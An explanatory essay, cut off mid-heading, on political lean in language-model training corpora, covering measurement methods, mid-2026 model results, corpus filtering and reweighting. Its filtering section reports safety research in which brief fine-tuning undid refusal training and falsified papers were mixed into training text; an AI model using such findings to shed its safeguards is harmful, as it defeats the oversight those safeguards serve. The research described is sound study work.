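# Removing political bias from a language model's training data: correcting the sources or including every perspective

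## What political bias in training text is, and how it reaches a model's answers

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by predicting which word comes next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models. A model learns to do this from a corpus, a body of text too large for anyone to read, which its developers gather mostly from the web. Some of that text argues about politics. A text or a model has a political lean if it consistently favours one political side. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2025) found that more of the political text leaned left than right in every training set it examined. Chatbots' answers tend to lean left too.

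One way to remove such a lean is to correct the corpus before training the model on it. Another is to leave the existing text alone and add sources until every side is represented. The choice affects whether the model's statements are true and whether the model takes sides, two things that readers easily confuse.

### From corpus to answer

Pretraining, by far the largest stage of training, teaches the model to predict each word in the corpus from the words before it. This produces a base model, which can continue any text but does not reliably answer questions. Post-training turns the base model into a chatbot by training it first on example answers and then on judgments about which of its possible answers are better.

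OLMo 3 is one model whose developers publish their training data. According to Ceron and colleagues, a broad collection of web documents, about four terabytes, accounts for 90 percent of the computation in pretraining. A smaller, more carefully filtered collection accounts for the other 10 percent, and the task is still next-word prediction. The model is then trained on three gigabytes of example dialogues and less than one gigabyte of preference data. Together, the dialogues and preferences amount to less than a thousandth of the pretraining text, but they come last and deal directly with how the model should answer.

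Next-word prediction reproduces what is frequent because pretraining adjusts the model to lower its average loss, which is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the corpus. The loss on each word is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to that word. Suppose "the tax cut was" occurs a hundred times in a corpus, followed by "unfair" seventy times and "overdue" thirty times. If the model gives "unfair" the probability *p* and "overdue" the rest, its average loss is −0.7 ln *p* − 0.3 ln(1 − *p*). This is 0.69 when *p* is 0.5 and 0.76 when *p* is 0.9. It is lowest, at 0.61, when *p* is 0.7, the frequency of "unfair" in the corpus. The same result holds for any number of possible next words.

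The formula contains no term for truth or fairness, so a statement becomes probable when many documents agree on it, whether or not it is true. The prediction also depends on all the preceding text, not just on how often each view appears in the corpus. After three paragraphs in the manner of a conservative magazine, "overdue" may well be more likely than "unfair". A base model can therefore write in many political voices, and a lean in the corpus matters most when the prompt gives no hint of a side. A chatbot that always picks the most likely word can also amplify that lean, turning a seventy-to-thirty majority for "unfair" in the corpus into answers that use "unfair" every time.

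Post-training can then strengthen, weaken or redirect the political leanings a model learned in pretraining, which makes it hard to infer the corpus's bias from the model's answers. Röttger, Hinck and colleagues (2025), in *IssueBench*, found that all the models they tested wrote in favour of legalising same-sex marriage, which Democratic voters overwhelmingly support. The models may have picked up a partisan position, or they may have generalised from post-training that trained them to encourage fairness and kindness. The researchers could not rule out either explanation.

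### Three faults under one name

People use "bias" for at least three different defects in a corpus, and a fix for one can be useless or harmful for another.

Training text can be biased because some sources are missing or rare. For example, a corpus might contain a thousand essays for abolishing the death penalty and ten for keeping it, all of them accurate and courteous. A model trained on it will argue fluently for abolition and weakly for retention. The thousand essays contain no errors to correct, and deleting most of them would even out the numbers without teaching the model any new arguments for retention. It would help to find more essays for retention, or at least to give the existing ten more weight in training.

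Other sources state facts correctly but frame them in one side's terms. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (Phan, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a speech that was well received but contained controversial claims. An account of the speech leaves a good impression of the speaker if it ends with the applause and a worse one if it ends with the controversy, even though the words are the same. Word choice can also slant a text. Two test questions in OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) are about the southern border of the United States, but one uses the phrase "racist border militarization" and the other describes a country "being invaded". A fact-checker would find little to correct in the account of the speech, and deleting it would remove its facts along with its slant. It could instead be rewritten in plainer terms or paired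 with a second text that uses the opposite frame.

Some sources state falsehoods. After Russia shelled a historic Ukrainian monastery in June 2026, outlets aligned with the Kremlin claimed that Ukraine had done the damage. This case comes from NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), an experiment with thirty questions about false narratives from China, Iran and Russia. The remedy for such a claim is to check it against the evidence and then delete it, correct it or mark it as unreliable. Adding the other side would create false balance, which means presenting two claims as equally supported when the evidence favours one. If a corpus held the Russian and Ukrainian accounts in equal numbers, next-word prediction would push the model towards treating them as equally likely, even though only one is true. A falsehood in circulation need not reach a model's answers,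 however. NPR reported that the chatbots handled these narratives surprisingly well.

A single partisan article can leave out the other side, use loaded words and get a number wrong. A program that gives the article one overall "bias score" doesn't show which of these problems need fixing.

### Truthfulness and neutrality

Truthfulness is how closely a model's factual statements match the evidence. Neutrality means not favouring one side on questions that evidence alone does not settle. Three questions about the death penalty show how the two differ.

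Not all American states allow the death penalty, and anyone can confirm this by looking up the law. A model asked whether they all do must say no to be truthful, and it needs to add nothing for the sake of neutrality, whether or not either party likes the answer.

*Does the death penalty deter murder?* This is also a question of fact, but researchers have long disagreed about the evidence. A truthful model reports the disagreement and how strong the studies on each side are, because a flat yes or no would overstate what anyone knows. To be neutral, the model should also hold both sides' studies to the same standard.

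People who agree on every fact can still disagree about whether the United States should keep the death penalty, because they weigh mercy, retribution and the risk of error differently. An answer to that question can therefore fail to be neutral without containing a false statement. *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) describes an answer from a model made by the Chinese company Alibaba. The answer favored abolition on the ground that human life is always valuable, and mentioned neither victims' families nor the possibility of deterrence. American readers perceived it as left-leaning.

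A model can also treat a settled question as a matter of opinion. In February 2024 a user asked Google's Gemini whether Elon Musk's memes or Hitler had done society more harm, and Gemini left the decision to the individual. Andrew Hall, a political economist at Stanford University, uses the episode in *AI's Political Architecture* to argue that a model has to distinguish two kinds of question: it should describe the perspectives where values compete and state the conclusion where the evidence is overwhelming. People also disagree about who is entitled to make that distinction.

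A model can treat parties unequally simply because it is inaccurate. *Polistemics* (2026) evaluates models as go-betweens for election information and scores faithfulness and impartiality separately. When the models had good information, their scores for the German parties all lay between 94 and 99 percent. When information was missing, vague or contradictory, wider gaps opened between some parties, mainly because of lapses in faithfulness and in the handling of uncertainty, while impartiality contributed little. Someone who saw only the gaps might have mistaken them for favouritism and chosen the wrong remedy.

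### How researchers measure a lean

The simplest way to measure a model's political bias is to give it a questionnaire meant for voters. The widely used Political Compass Test has 62 propositions and four possible answers, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", with no neutral option. It places the respondent on an economic and a social axis. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* uses the test to study how chatbots have shifted with American politics. Stephanie Brandl and colleagues used a Danish test that matches voters with candidates, and found that the chatbots were at the centre or to the left of it, according to the University of Copenhagen's *Researchers* (2026).

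Questionnaires are cheap and easy to repeat, but users rarely question models this way. For *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (2024), Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues gave the Political Compass Test to ten models without forcing them to choose an answer. Even the most compliant model failed to pick an option on about a quarter of the propositions, and several never or almost never picked one. When the researchers did force a choice, the results depended heavily on the wording of the request. Asking GPT-3.5 to "state" its opinion instead of asking how it "perceives" the proposition moved its position on the test's chart by more than the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump. On 19 of the 62 propositions, the same model mostly agreed in multiple choice but mostly disagreed when it wrote freely. Still, both models tested with reworded requests stayed in the left-libertarian quarter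 under every version. A questionnaire may therefore show the direction of a model's lean correctly but be a poor measure of its size.

A second method lets the model answer in its own words and asks people of both parties to judge the answers. The political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall put 30 contested questions to 24 models and showed the anonymous answers in pairs to 10,007 Americans, who made 180,126 evaluations. These figures come from Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025). On 18 of the 30 questions, both Republicans and Democrats saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning, Harrison reports. They rated Google's models the least slanted and OpenAI's the most. In a new round in late summer 2025, Hall writes, Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI, replaced OpenAI's models as the most left-leaning.

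The Democrats' ratings are the valuable part of this evidence because they show that Republicans aren't the only ones who see a slant. But the method measures perception, and Hall concedes that readers may find a false answer neutral and a correct one slanted. The team chose questions about values partly for that reason. All the raters were American, and surveys of this size cost too much to run for every new model.

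To reach a larger scale, Röttger and colleagues used a language model instead of human judges in *IssueBench* to sort answers into for, against and neutral. They collected 3,916 writing requests from real conversations, such as "write a blog about", and combined them with 212 issues. All eight models they tested took a consistent stance, sometimes neutral, on at least 70 percent of the issues. The researchers could compare the models with American voters on twenty issues. On a scale from −1 (everyone against) to +1 (everyone in favour), the models were about 0.3 away from Democratic voters and about 0.8 away from Republican voters. The researchers say that these twenty issues may not represent American politics. A consistent stance is also not always a fault, since the models consistently wrote against domestic violence.

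The third method, paired prompts, compares how a model responds to requests from opposing political sides. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test with 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics, each pair containing one request from each side. A model loses marks if it writes three careful paragraphs for one position and a few bullet points for the opposing one. Four of the six models tested scored between 94 and 97 percent, while OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 89 percent and Meta's Llama 4 scored 66 percent.

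Such a test catches favouritism that no single answer reveals, but it misses a model that flatters everyone or misinforms both sides equally. Phan and colleagues therefore score even framing and helpfulness separately. A model that hedges every answer scores well on framing and badly on helpfulness, while a model that adopts each user's slant does the reverse.

The results of paired tests also depend on the grader, which is usually another language model. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that GPT-5 sometimes graded a pair of answers as even-handed when one of them sounded helpful but didn't do what the user had asked. Hall objects, more fundamentally, that companies should not grade their own work.

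All three methods share the weakness that one answer to one wording is poor evidence of where a model stands. *Clash of Languages* (Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues, 2026) measured this by asking 11 models in 16 languages to argue for a position, argue against it and write neutrally, then locating the neutral text between the two arguments. About 88 percent of the variation came from differences between prompts on the same topic, in the same language and to the same model. Of the remaining, systematic variation, the language of the prompt accounted for 62 percent and the choice of model for only 12 percent. Three AI judges grading the same pairs of answers also passed different shares as even-handed, from 85.9 to 97.2 percent, although they agreed on which topics were worst.

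### The models of mid-2026

In mid-2026 the Washington Post tested whether six leading models gave balanced answers to controversial political questions, checking whether each answer contained only left-leaning arguments, only right-leaning ones or both. Hindi (2026) summarises the analysis in *Are AI chatbots politically biased?*, and The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* gives the results. Of the answers from OpenAI's GPT-5.5, 80 percent contained only left-leaning arguments and one contained only right-leaning ones. The share of purely left-leaning answers was 70 percent for DeepSeek V4 Pro, 43 percent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and 40 percent for Grok 4.3. For Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, 93 percent of answers included both sides and the other 7 percent included only the left-leaning side.

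The sixth model, Arya, comes from the right-wing platform Gab, which advertises its "conservative principles". Half of Arya's answers were purely left-leaning, twelve times as many as were purely right-leaning. Grok also leaned left more often than right, but on trans rights it argued only the right-leaning side, in line with Musk's public position. The Decoder suspects that Grok learned from the same data as its competitors, or from their outputs, and that someone then intervened on particular topics. That would fit the different roles of pretraining and post-training, but the test recorded only answers, so it cannot confirm this explanation.

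Four of these models also appear in the paired test by Phan and colleagues. For each model, the table shows the Post's share of purely left-leaning answers and the two scores from the paired test. Higher scores mean more even framing and more real help.

| Model | Only left-leaning arguments | Even framing | Real help |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 80% | 38.0% | 76.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 70% | 33.2% | 78.8% |
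| Grok 4.3 | 40% | 25.2% | 71.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7% | 40.5% | 72.8% |

GPT-5.5 and Gemini are at opposite ends of the Post's ranking but score almost the same in the paired test. The two tests measure different behaviour. The Post counted which side's arguments appeared in answers to political questions, whereas Phan and colleagues told the models to praise or criticise matched subjects, such as socialism and capitalism, and compared the tone. A model can present both sides when the prompt leaves the form of the answer open and still write a harsher attack on one side than on the other.

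Neither test checks facts. A model that presented two sides of everything would look perfect by the Post's measure, even on questions with one correct answer. The Decoder points out that some right-leaning positions in the test conflict with scientific consensus. The figures are good evidence that most leading models of mid-2026 argued the left-leaning side more readily, but we can't tell from them how much of this came from missing sources, framing, falsehoods or post-training.

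Developers have four remedies. They can correct the corpus before training, by deleting documents, rewriting them or giving some less weight. They can include sources from every side, so that the model learns each position from the people who hold it. They can keep every source and label it, so that the model learns where a claim comes from or how reliable its source is. Or they can leave the corpus as it is and correct the model afterwards, with example answers and ratings that reward accuracy and even treatment.

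## The case for correcting the sources before training

Next-word prediction teaches a model whatever its corpus contains, so the surest way to keep a falsehood out of a model's answers seems to be keeping it out of the corpus. A model never trained on the claim that Ukraine shelled its own monastery is unlikely to write it. Developers can correct slant in a similar way. If seventy of a hundred documents call a tax cut "unfair" and thirty call it "overdue", a developer can give each of the seventy three-sevenths of the weight of the others, and the model will learn that the two words are equally likely.

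Those who favour correction also argue that post-training comes too late. Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) write in *Safety Pretraining* that "alignment is not unlearning", because post-training teaches a chatbot not to say something but does not remove it from the underlying model. They pretrained a model on raw web text, taught it in post-training to refuse harmful requests, and then trained it briefly on school mathematics. Although the mathematics had nothing to do with safety, the model then complied with 38.8 percent of the harmful requests in their tests. A political lean that post-training only hides might return in the same way whenever a customer adapts the model to a new purpose.

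### Musk's plan to rewrite the corpus

Elon Musk proposed the most ambitious version of this remedy in a post on X on 20 June 2025, as Ngo (2025) reports in *Elon Musk says he is using his AI tool Grok*. Musk had already complained that AI models suffered from an ideological "mind virus", according to Business Today (2025), and that Grok was "parroting legacy media", according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk wants to rewrite "the entire corpus of human knowledge"*. In the June post, he wrote that any model trained on "uncorrected data" contains "far too much garbage".

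Musk planned to start with Grok 3.5, which he considered calling Grok 4. It would be a reasoning model, which works through a problem in writing before it answers. The model would "rewrite the entire corpus of human knowledge, adding missing information and deleting errors", and xAI would then train a new model on the result. The plan addresses missing sources and falsehoods. Musk did not mention framing, but the model would also choose the wording of every document it rewrote.

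Musk also asked users of X to send in "divisive facts" that are "politically incorrect, but nonetheless factually true". Axios reports in *Elon Musk wants to put his thumb on the AI scale* that the suggestions included Holocaust denial and other conspiracy theories. The plan requires telling neglected truths from popular falsehoods, which an open call for submissions can't do. Rumman Chowdhury, an AI researcher who once worked for Musk at Twitter, told Axios that changing the training data would be "fairly expensive" but that Musk's company might well try.

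It is unclear whether xAI has rewritten its training corpus. Grok 4.5, released in July 2026, was trained partly on data from the programming company Cursor, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家 (*马斯克：SpaceX的工程数据将被用于训练Grok大模型*, 2026). Musk's rocket company SpaceX, which had bought Cursor and now presents Grok as part of its own business, has also discussed buying customer records from defunct startups to train Grok (Constantin, *SpaceX weighs buying data from troubled startups to train its AI models*, 2026). For Grok 5, still unreleased on 7 December 2026, Musk plans to use 25 years of SpaceX's data, according to 新智元 (*Grok 5，究竟能有多强？*, 2026). All of this is new text for the corpus. xAI has also published Grokipedia, an encyclopedia written by Grok, but this is not a rewritten corpus either.

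These reports don't indicate whether xAI has trained any Grok model on corrected text, because developers disclose little about their corpora. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (Stranisci and Hardmeier, 2025) surveys 55 technical reports on language models and lists the Grok-2 report among those that do not mention filtering for harmful content. The evidence on correction therefore comes from smaller experiments in which researchers controlled the corpus.

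### How filtering works

A corpus may contain hundreds of millions of documents, so developers use a classifier to sort them. This is usually a small model trained on labelled examples to recognise an unwanted kind of text. It gives each document a score, say between 0 and 1. The developer then removes documents that score above a set threshold or has another model rewrite them.

No classifier is perfect, so a filter will miss some slanted text and remove some good text at any threshold. In an invented example, 50,000 of a corpus's million documents are slanted. At a high threshold, the filter might catch 60 percent of the slanted documents and 2 percent of the others, removing 30,000 slanted documents and 19,000 good ones. At a lower threshold, it might catch 90 percent of the slanted documents and 10 percent of the others, removing 45,000 slanted documents and 95,000 good ones. Lowering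 the threshold therefore removes another 15,000 slanted documents, but also another 76,000 good ones.

Recall, the share of unwanted documents that the filter catches, rises here from 60 to 90 percent, while precision, the share of caught documents that are unwanted, falls from 61 to 32 percent. Precision drops most when unwanted documents are rare, because even a small error rate among the many good documents means that the filter catches a large number of them by mistake.

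The right threshold depends on how bad each mistake is. Suppose the score *p* is the true probability that a document is unwanted, that keeping an unwanted document does harm *M*, and that dropping a good one does harm *L*. Keeping the document then does an average harm of *pM*, and dropping it does an average harm of (1 − *p*)*L*, so dropping is better when *p* is greater than *L*/(*L* + *M*). If both mistakes are equally bad, the threshold should be 0.5.

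O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, set their main threshold at 0.0105. By the formula, that threshold is right only if failing to remove one harmful document is about 94 times as bad as removing a good one. They chose a value that removed about 5 percent of one of their collections, rather than deriving it from the formula, and they preferred removing too much to removing too little. That preference is easy to defend for their target, which was biology that could help someone build a weapon. It would be much harder to justify removing 94 fair newspaper articles to get rid of one slanted one.

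### Filtering out a bounded topic

*Deep Ignorance* is the best evidence that filtering can work. O'Brien and colleagues wanted to protect models that anyone can download and modify, and asked whether a model trained without text on dangerous biology would still lack that knowledge after someone modified it.

They used a language model to extract technical terms from 15,231 papers that experts had collected. A second check left 6,178 terms. They flagged any document that contained at least two of these terms, which included about 8 percent of the web pages in the corpus. The stronger version of the filter removed every flagged document. The weaker version passed them to a classifier, which returned the harmless ones to the corpus. On a test set made up largely of biology papers and flagged web pages, the word list had a recall of 98 percent but a precision of only 44 percent, so more than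 half of the documents it flagged were harmless. Building and running the whole system took less than 1 percent of the computation needed to train a model.

The researchers then trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. The models had the same design and trained on the same amount of text, differing only in how that text was filtered. The researchers tested dangerous knowledge with four-choice questions, so guessing would score 25 percent on average. In one version of the test, the model was shown all four answers together. In the other, the researchers compared the probabilities it assigned to each answer separately.

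| Filter | Dangerous biology, answers shown | Dangerous biology, answers separate | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Word list throughout | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Word list, with classifier in the final phase | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |
| Word list and classifier throughout | 35.3% | 25.7% | 57.4% |

When they could not compare the answers, the filtered models did about as well as guessing. Their general ability hardly changed, and in two of these three cases it rose slightly. The effect of filtering also lasted when O'Brien and colleagues trained the models for 10,000 more steps on about 300 million tokens, or word pieces, of papers on the missing biology. Filtering withstood more than ten times as much of this training as post-training safeguards alone. Training on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid one of those safeguards but did not weaken the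 effect of filtering.

The protection ended when the researchers put the relevant passage in the prompt, because the filtered models could then read it and answer well. Chatbots that search the web routinely add passages to their prompts in this way, so a model trained on a perfectly corrected corpus can still pick up new propaganda and repeat it.

Another experiment was closer to Musk's plan, though it aimed to introduce errors rather than correct them. O'Brien and colleagues had a language model rewrite the dangerous papers so that they were wrong, then mixed these false versions into the training text. They expected the filtered models to become even more ignorant, but the models' scores often rose. They suspect that the false papers made the models familiar enough with biology to guess better on the test, and that papers falsified one at a time did not teach the models a coherent set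 of false beliefs.

### Rewriting instead of deleting

Maini and colleagues object to relying only on deletion because harmful documents often contain facts worth knowing. A model should know about the Holocaust, for example, but some of the text about it is hateful. Their method therefore sorts documents by how harmful they are and treats each level differently.

The researchers scored every document from 0 (safe) to 5 with two classifiers and used the higher score, to miss as little unsafe material as possible. They left documents scoring 0 unchanged. A language model, Llama 3.1, rewrote those scoring 1 to 3, with instructions to keep the facts, explain why the subject is sensitive and make every sentence safe to read alone. The researchers turned documents scoring 4 or 5 into dialogues in which an assistant declines a harmful request, and also turned these dialogues into moral lessons.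 They trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on different combinations of this material, gave each the same post-training and extra mathematics, and counted how often each model complied with harmful requests.

| Pretraining text | Harmful requests complied with |
|---|---|
| Raw web text | 38.8% |
| Only documents with a score of 0 | 43.8% |
| The same, plus rewritten documents | 33.6% |
| The same, plus refusal dialogues | 25.1% |
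| The same, plus moral lessons | 20.0% |

Training on only the safest text made the model more likely to comply with harmful requests than training on everything. This counts against the idea that a model can't repeat what it never read. Maini and colleagues explain that a model trained on no harmful text doesn't learn how to respond to it. Adding the rewritten documents lowered the compliance rate by ten points, to five points below the rate for the raw corpus. Maini and colleagues credit the moral lessons with the largest gain, although their own figures show that the lessons produced the smallest of the three reductions.

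The compliance rate doesn't measure how accurate the rewritten documents were. One of the paper's examples is a web page about a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota. The page gives the place and the year, and mentions that such postcards were popular souvenirs. Llama turned it into a conversation between a parent and a child. The excerpt in the paper omits all three facts, and the child describes people "hanging from trees". The original page doesn't mention trees, and the mob used a lamp post. The rewritten text is gentler but less accurate, which is a serious drawback if a corpus is being corrected to make a model more truthful.

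### From dangerous biology to political slant

Neither experiment dealt with politics, but O'Brien and colleagues' explanation of why deletion worked for biology and failed for harmful behaviour bears on political text too. They suspect that filtering suppresses knowledge but not propensities. Precise knowledge, such as the steps of a laboratory method, comes from a small number of documents, and a model that hasn't read them can't work it out. A propensity, such as a tendency to be rude or to go along with harmful requests, needs no precise knowledge and can emerge from many kinds of text. They present this explanation as a hypothesis, and it fits the results so far.

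Correction may work best on political falsehoods such as the claim that Ukraine shelled the monastery, which is specific, appears in a limited number of documents and is hard to guess from the rest of the corpus. A developer could search for it much as O'Brien and colleagues searched for virology documents. But a model that wasn't trained on the claim can't warn a user who has just read it, so the developer might do better to keep the false report and add a correction.

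Slanted framing looks more like a propensity, because it runs through news, textbooks, novels and forum posts that few people would call political. A filter could remove the most partisan articles, but the milder slant in everything else would remain. The filter would also remove some useful knowledge. A model that had never read either "racist border militarization" or a country "being invaded" would struggle to explain why each phrase offends many readers.

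The biology filter also started from a reliable set of dangerous papers chosen by experts. The papers and the matching tests cost more than $200,000 to produce, according to their makers. Specialists can largely agree on whether a paper describes how to alter a virus. There is no comparable collection of slanted documents that both parties would accept, short of one that a government imposes. A classifier trained on one group's labels would apply that group's idea of slant to the whole corpus.

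Defenders of correction can reply that it doesn't need to be complete. Next-word prediction reflects how often things appear in the training data, so removing part of an imbalance should reduce the model's lean in proportion. Rewriting can also change the framing of documents that nobody would want to delete. Both arguments are reasonable, but they need a test on political text as rigorous as the one in *Deep Ignorance*, with otherwise identical models trained on corrected and uncorrected versions of a corpus.

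### What filters remove by accident

Developers have filtered web text for years, mostly to remove obscenity and bad writing. An early example is C4, a large web corpus whose makers dropped every page containing a word from a list of "bad" words, originally used to keep those words out of a search engine's suggestions. Dodge and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, sorted 100,000 of the dropped pages by topic. Only 31 percent fell into groups that were largely sexual. Other groups dealt with medicine, science, law and politics, and the dropped pages included legislative debates on same-sex marriage. The list also removed 42 percent of pages in African American English and 32 percent in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2 percent in White-aligned English.

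Quality filters can favour some groups too. The filter for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, preferred web pages that resembled books, Wikipedia and pages popular on Reddit. Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022), in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, rebuilt this filter and ran it on 910,000 articles from American high school newspapers. Newspapers from richer, more urban and better-educated places scored higher, as did those from counties that leaned Democratic. The correlation with voting was not adjusted for other factors, so wealth or city life may explain it. Rural newspapers still scored lower when the researchers held house prices, education and school size constant, although all these factors together accounted for only 14 percent of the variation between schools.

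The same study compared the filter's scores for about 9,900 articles from factually reliable news outlets and 7,700 from unreliable ones. The filter could identify polished prose, but its scores did not differ significantly between the two groups, so they were not a guide to whether an article was true.

These filters are old, and developers have since replaced many word lists with classifiers, but filtering still removes some groups' text more than others'. *AboutMe* (2024) applied ten quality and language filters to websites whose owners describe themselves, and found that the filters removed some occupations' pages more than others. Stranisci and Hardmeier ran seven filters over web text that mentions people by name. Word lists and toxicity classifiers removed at most about 4 percent of the text about any group, and some of them removed a larger share of the text about women than about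 men. Quality filters, which sound least like censorship, removed between 11 and 45 percent, with a larger share removed from the text about men.

In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) asked two linguistics students to review 500 sentences that automated filters had checked. The students would have kept 88.5 percent of the sentences the filters had flagged, including a film review that mentioned an African American drag queen. That figure probably overstates the usual error rate, because the sample deliberately included many sentences on which the filters disagreed. The filters also often missed explicit hate speech.

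Developers who filter have good answers to some of these objections. Every developer has to select, as Gururangan and colleagues acknowledge, since nobody can collect a fair sample of everything ever written. O'Brien and colleagues regard better classifiers as a solvable engineering problem, and their second stage kept nearly half of the documents that the word list alone would have removed from the final phase of training. Maini and colleagues address the objection that filtering loses information by rewriting text instead of deleting it. But O'Brien and colleagues concede that their filters may have changed the models in ways that standard tests don't detect. Those tests cover school subjects, common sense and reading comprehension, so a model could score just as well on them even if every rural newspaper had been removed from its training data.

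## The case for including sources from every side

One argument for inclusion is that filtering, rewriting and reweighting can change only what is already in the corpus. Editing one side's documents doesn't supply the other side's missing ones, so a developer who wants a model to know a view must find text by people who hold it.

Correction needs something to correct, but a view rarely disappears from a corpus altogether, so editing may still be able to recover it. Essays for abolishing the death penalty often describe what its supporters believe, if only to rebut it, and a language model could expand those descriptions into new essays. The case for inclusion therefore depends on such second-hand versions being worse than the originals. John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that they are.

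### Mill on hearing opponents

Mill defends free discussion even of opinions that are true. "He who knows only his own side of the case, knows little of that," he writes, because someone who can't answer the objections has no ground for preferring one opinion to another. He says students must hear the objections in their most persuasive form from "persons who actually believe them", and not only from their own teachers, who present them together with a refutation. Mill's model is Cicero, who studied his adversary's case at least as hard as his own.

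If a training corpus presents one political side mainly through its opponents' descriptions, the model learns the arguments those opponents chose to answer, in the opponents' words. It will probably repeat them that way when a user asks for the best case for that side.

Mill also describes how the Catholic Church let trusted clergy read heretical books in order to answer them, while lay people needed special permission. He disliked the arrangement, but it rests on the sound observation that people who have to answer objections need to know them. A chatbot that regularly answers political questions is more like the clergy than the lay people, so even a developer who would rather keep a text from the public may have a reason to train on it.

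Mill exempts mathematics, where "all the argument is on one side", from his case for hearing opposing views, and he expects the number of undisputed truths to grow as humanity improves. His argument doesn't require a developer to collect essays making the false claim that every American state allows the death penalty. Where an important truth has no living opponents, he wants a skilful devil's advocate to invent their arguments. That gives some support to using machine-written text, but only as a substitute when real opponents are missing, and the death penalty has many living supporters.

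A more serious difficulty is that Mill's argument assumes a reader who weighs reasons, and predicting the next word doesn't require weighing them. The argument still gives reason to expect that a model trained on all sides will know about each one, but much less reason to expect that it will work out which one is right.

### How far reweighting can go

Because next-word prediction matches the frequencies in the corpus, a model's answers are a mixture of its sources' answers. Suppose that group *g* of the sources has share *w_g* of the corpus and gives answer *a* with probability *p_g*(*a*). An idealised model, one that matches the corpus exactly and has no hint of who is speaking, then gives answer *a* with probability

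*P*(*a*) = Σ *w_g* *p_g*(*a*),

where the sum runs over all the groups. Say that 75 percent of the documents on the minimum wage are left-leaning and favour raising it with probability 0.9, while the other 25 percent are right-leaning and favour raising it with probability 0.2. The model favours the rise with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.2, or 0.725.

To reweight the corpus, a developer multiplies each document's weight by its group's target share divided by the group's actual share. For equal shares, each left-leaning document gets a weight of 0.5/0.75, or two-thirds, and each right-leaning document gets 0.5/0.25, or 2. The model now produces an answer favouring the rise with probability 0.55.

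The result is above 0.5 because the left-leaning documents are more united for the rise than the right-leaning ones are against it. To bring it down to 0.5, the developer would have to cut the left-leaning share to three-sevenths, or about 43 percent. A developer who promises "balance" therefore has to choose between giving both sides equal space in the data and making both answers equally likely.

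Whatever the target, the answer stays between 0.2 and 0.9, since an average can't lie outside the numbers that go into it. Without any right-leaning documents, the answer is 0.9 regardless of the weights. The weight for the missing group would be its target share divided by zero, which is undefined.

Survey researchers know this limit well. Sarig, Galili and Eilat (2023), who present a Meta program for reweighting unrepresentative surveys in *balance*, warn that a survey of people in the United States can't represent Canadians, however much background information it includes. A larger sample from the same group doesn't help either. In 1936 the magazine *Literary Digest* received about 2.4 million replies to its election poll and predicted that Alf Landon would decisively beat Franklin Roosevelt, who won easily. It had polled its own readers and people on telephone and club membership lists,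 so it missed many poorer voters.

Reweighting can increase the influence of a group that is present but rare, but it reduces the effective sample size, which is the number of equally weighted documents that would carry as much information as the weighted ones. *Weighted Extensions of the Kolmogorov-Smirnov, Cramer-von Mises, and Anderson-Darling Tests* (2026) gives the statistician Leslie Kish's formula for this size as the square of the sum of the weights, divided by the sum of the squared weights.

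If 1,000 documents are split 75 to 25 between two groups, reweighting the groups to equal shares gives each of the 750 majority documents a weight of two-thirds and each of the 250 minority documents a weight of 2. The weights add up to 1,000 and their squares to 1,333, so the effective sample size is 1,000,000/1,333, or 750. With two groups, the formula simplifies to 4*nw*(1 − *w*), where *n* is the number of documents and *w* is either group's original share. If the split is 98 to 2, the effective sample size is only about 78.

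The table compares three ways of reaching equal shares: reweighting, deleting majority documents, and adding new minority ones. The middle row uses a real split from RefinedWeb, a large filtered web corpus. Ceron and colleagues traced some of its documents to left- or right-leaning news outlets, and 85.9 percent of those documents came from left-leaning outlets.

| Split of 1,000 documents | Delete until equal | Reweight until equal | Add until equal |
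|---|---|---|---|
| 75 / 25 | 500 | 750 | 1,500 |
| 85.9 / 14.1 | 282 | 484 | 1,718 |
| 98 / 2 | 40 | 78 | 1,960 |

Reweighting always does better than deletion, but adding sources does better than both, and its advantage grows as the minority's share of the documents shrinks. Kish's formula measures the precision of an average, so these numbers are only a rough guide for a language model. Still, the danger of reweighting is real. In the last row, each of the twenty minority documents counts 49 times as much as a majority document, and the model may learn the phrases and quirks of twenty authors as if they belonged to half the country.

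### When the prompt reveals the speaker

The mixture formula fails when the wording of the prompt reveals the author's politics. Each group's weight is then the probability that the group wrote the text so far, rather than its share of the corpus. By Bayes' rule, this probability is proportional to the group's share multiplied by its probability of writing such a text.

Suppose that right-leaning authors are twenty times as likely as left-leaning ones to open an article in a certain way. After that opening, the weight of the right-leaning group rises from 0.25 to 0.87, and the probability that the article will favour a higher minimum wage falls from 0.725 to 0.29. If the developer had reweighted the corpus to equal shares, the probability after the same opening would be 0.23. Reweighting therefore lowers the probability by only 0.06 after this opening, compared with 0.175 without it.

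Increasing a group's weight twentyfold has no effect if the training data contains nothing from that group. Including every group therefore matters more than getting the proportions right, at least for users who ask for a particular side's view. The proportions still matter for questions that carry no hint of politics.

### Toxic text and easier correction

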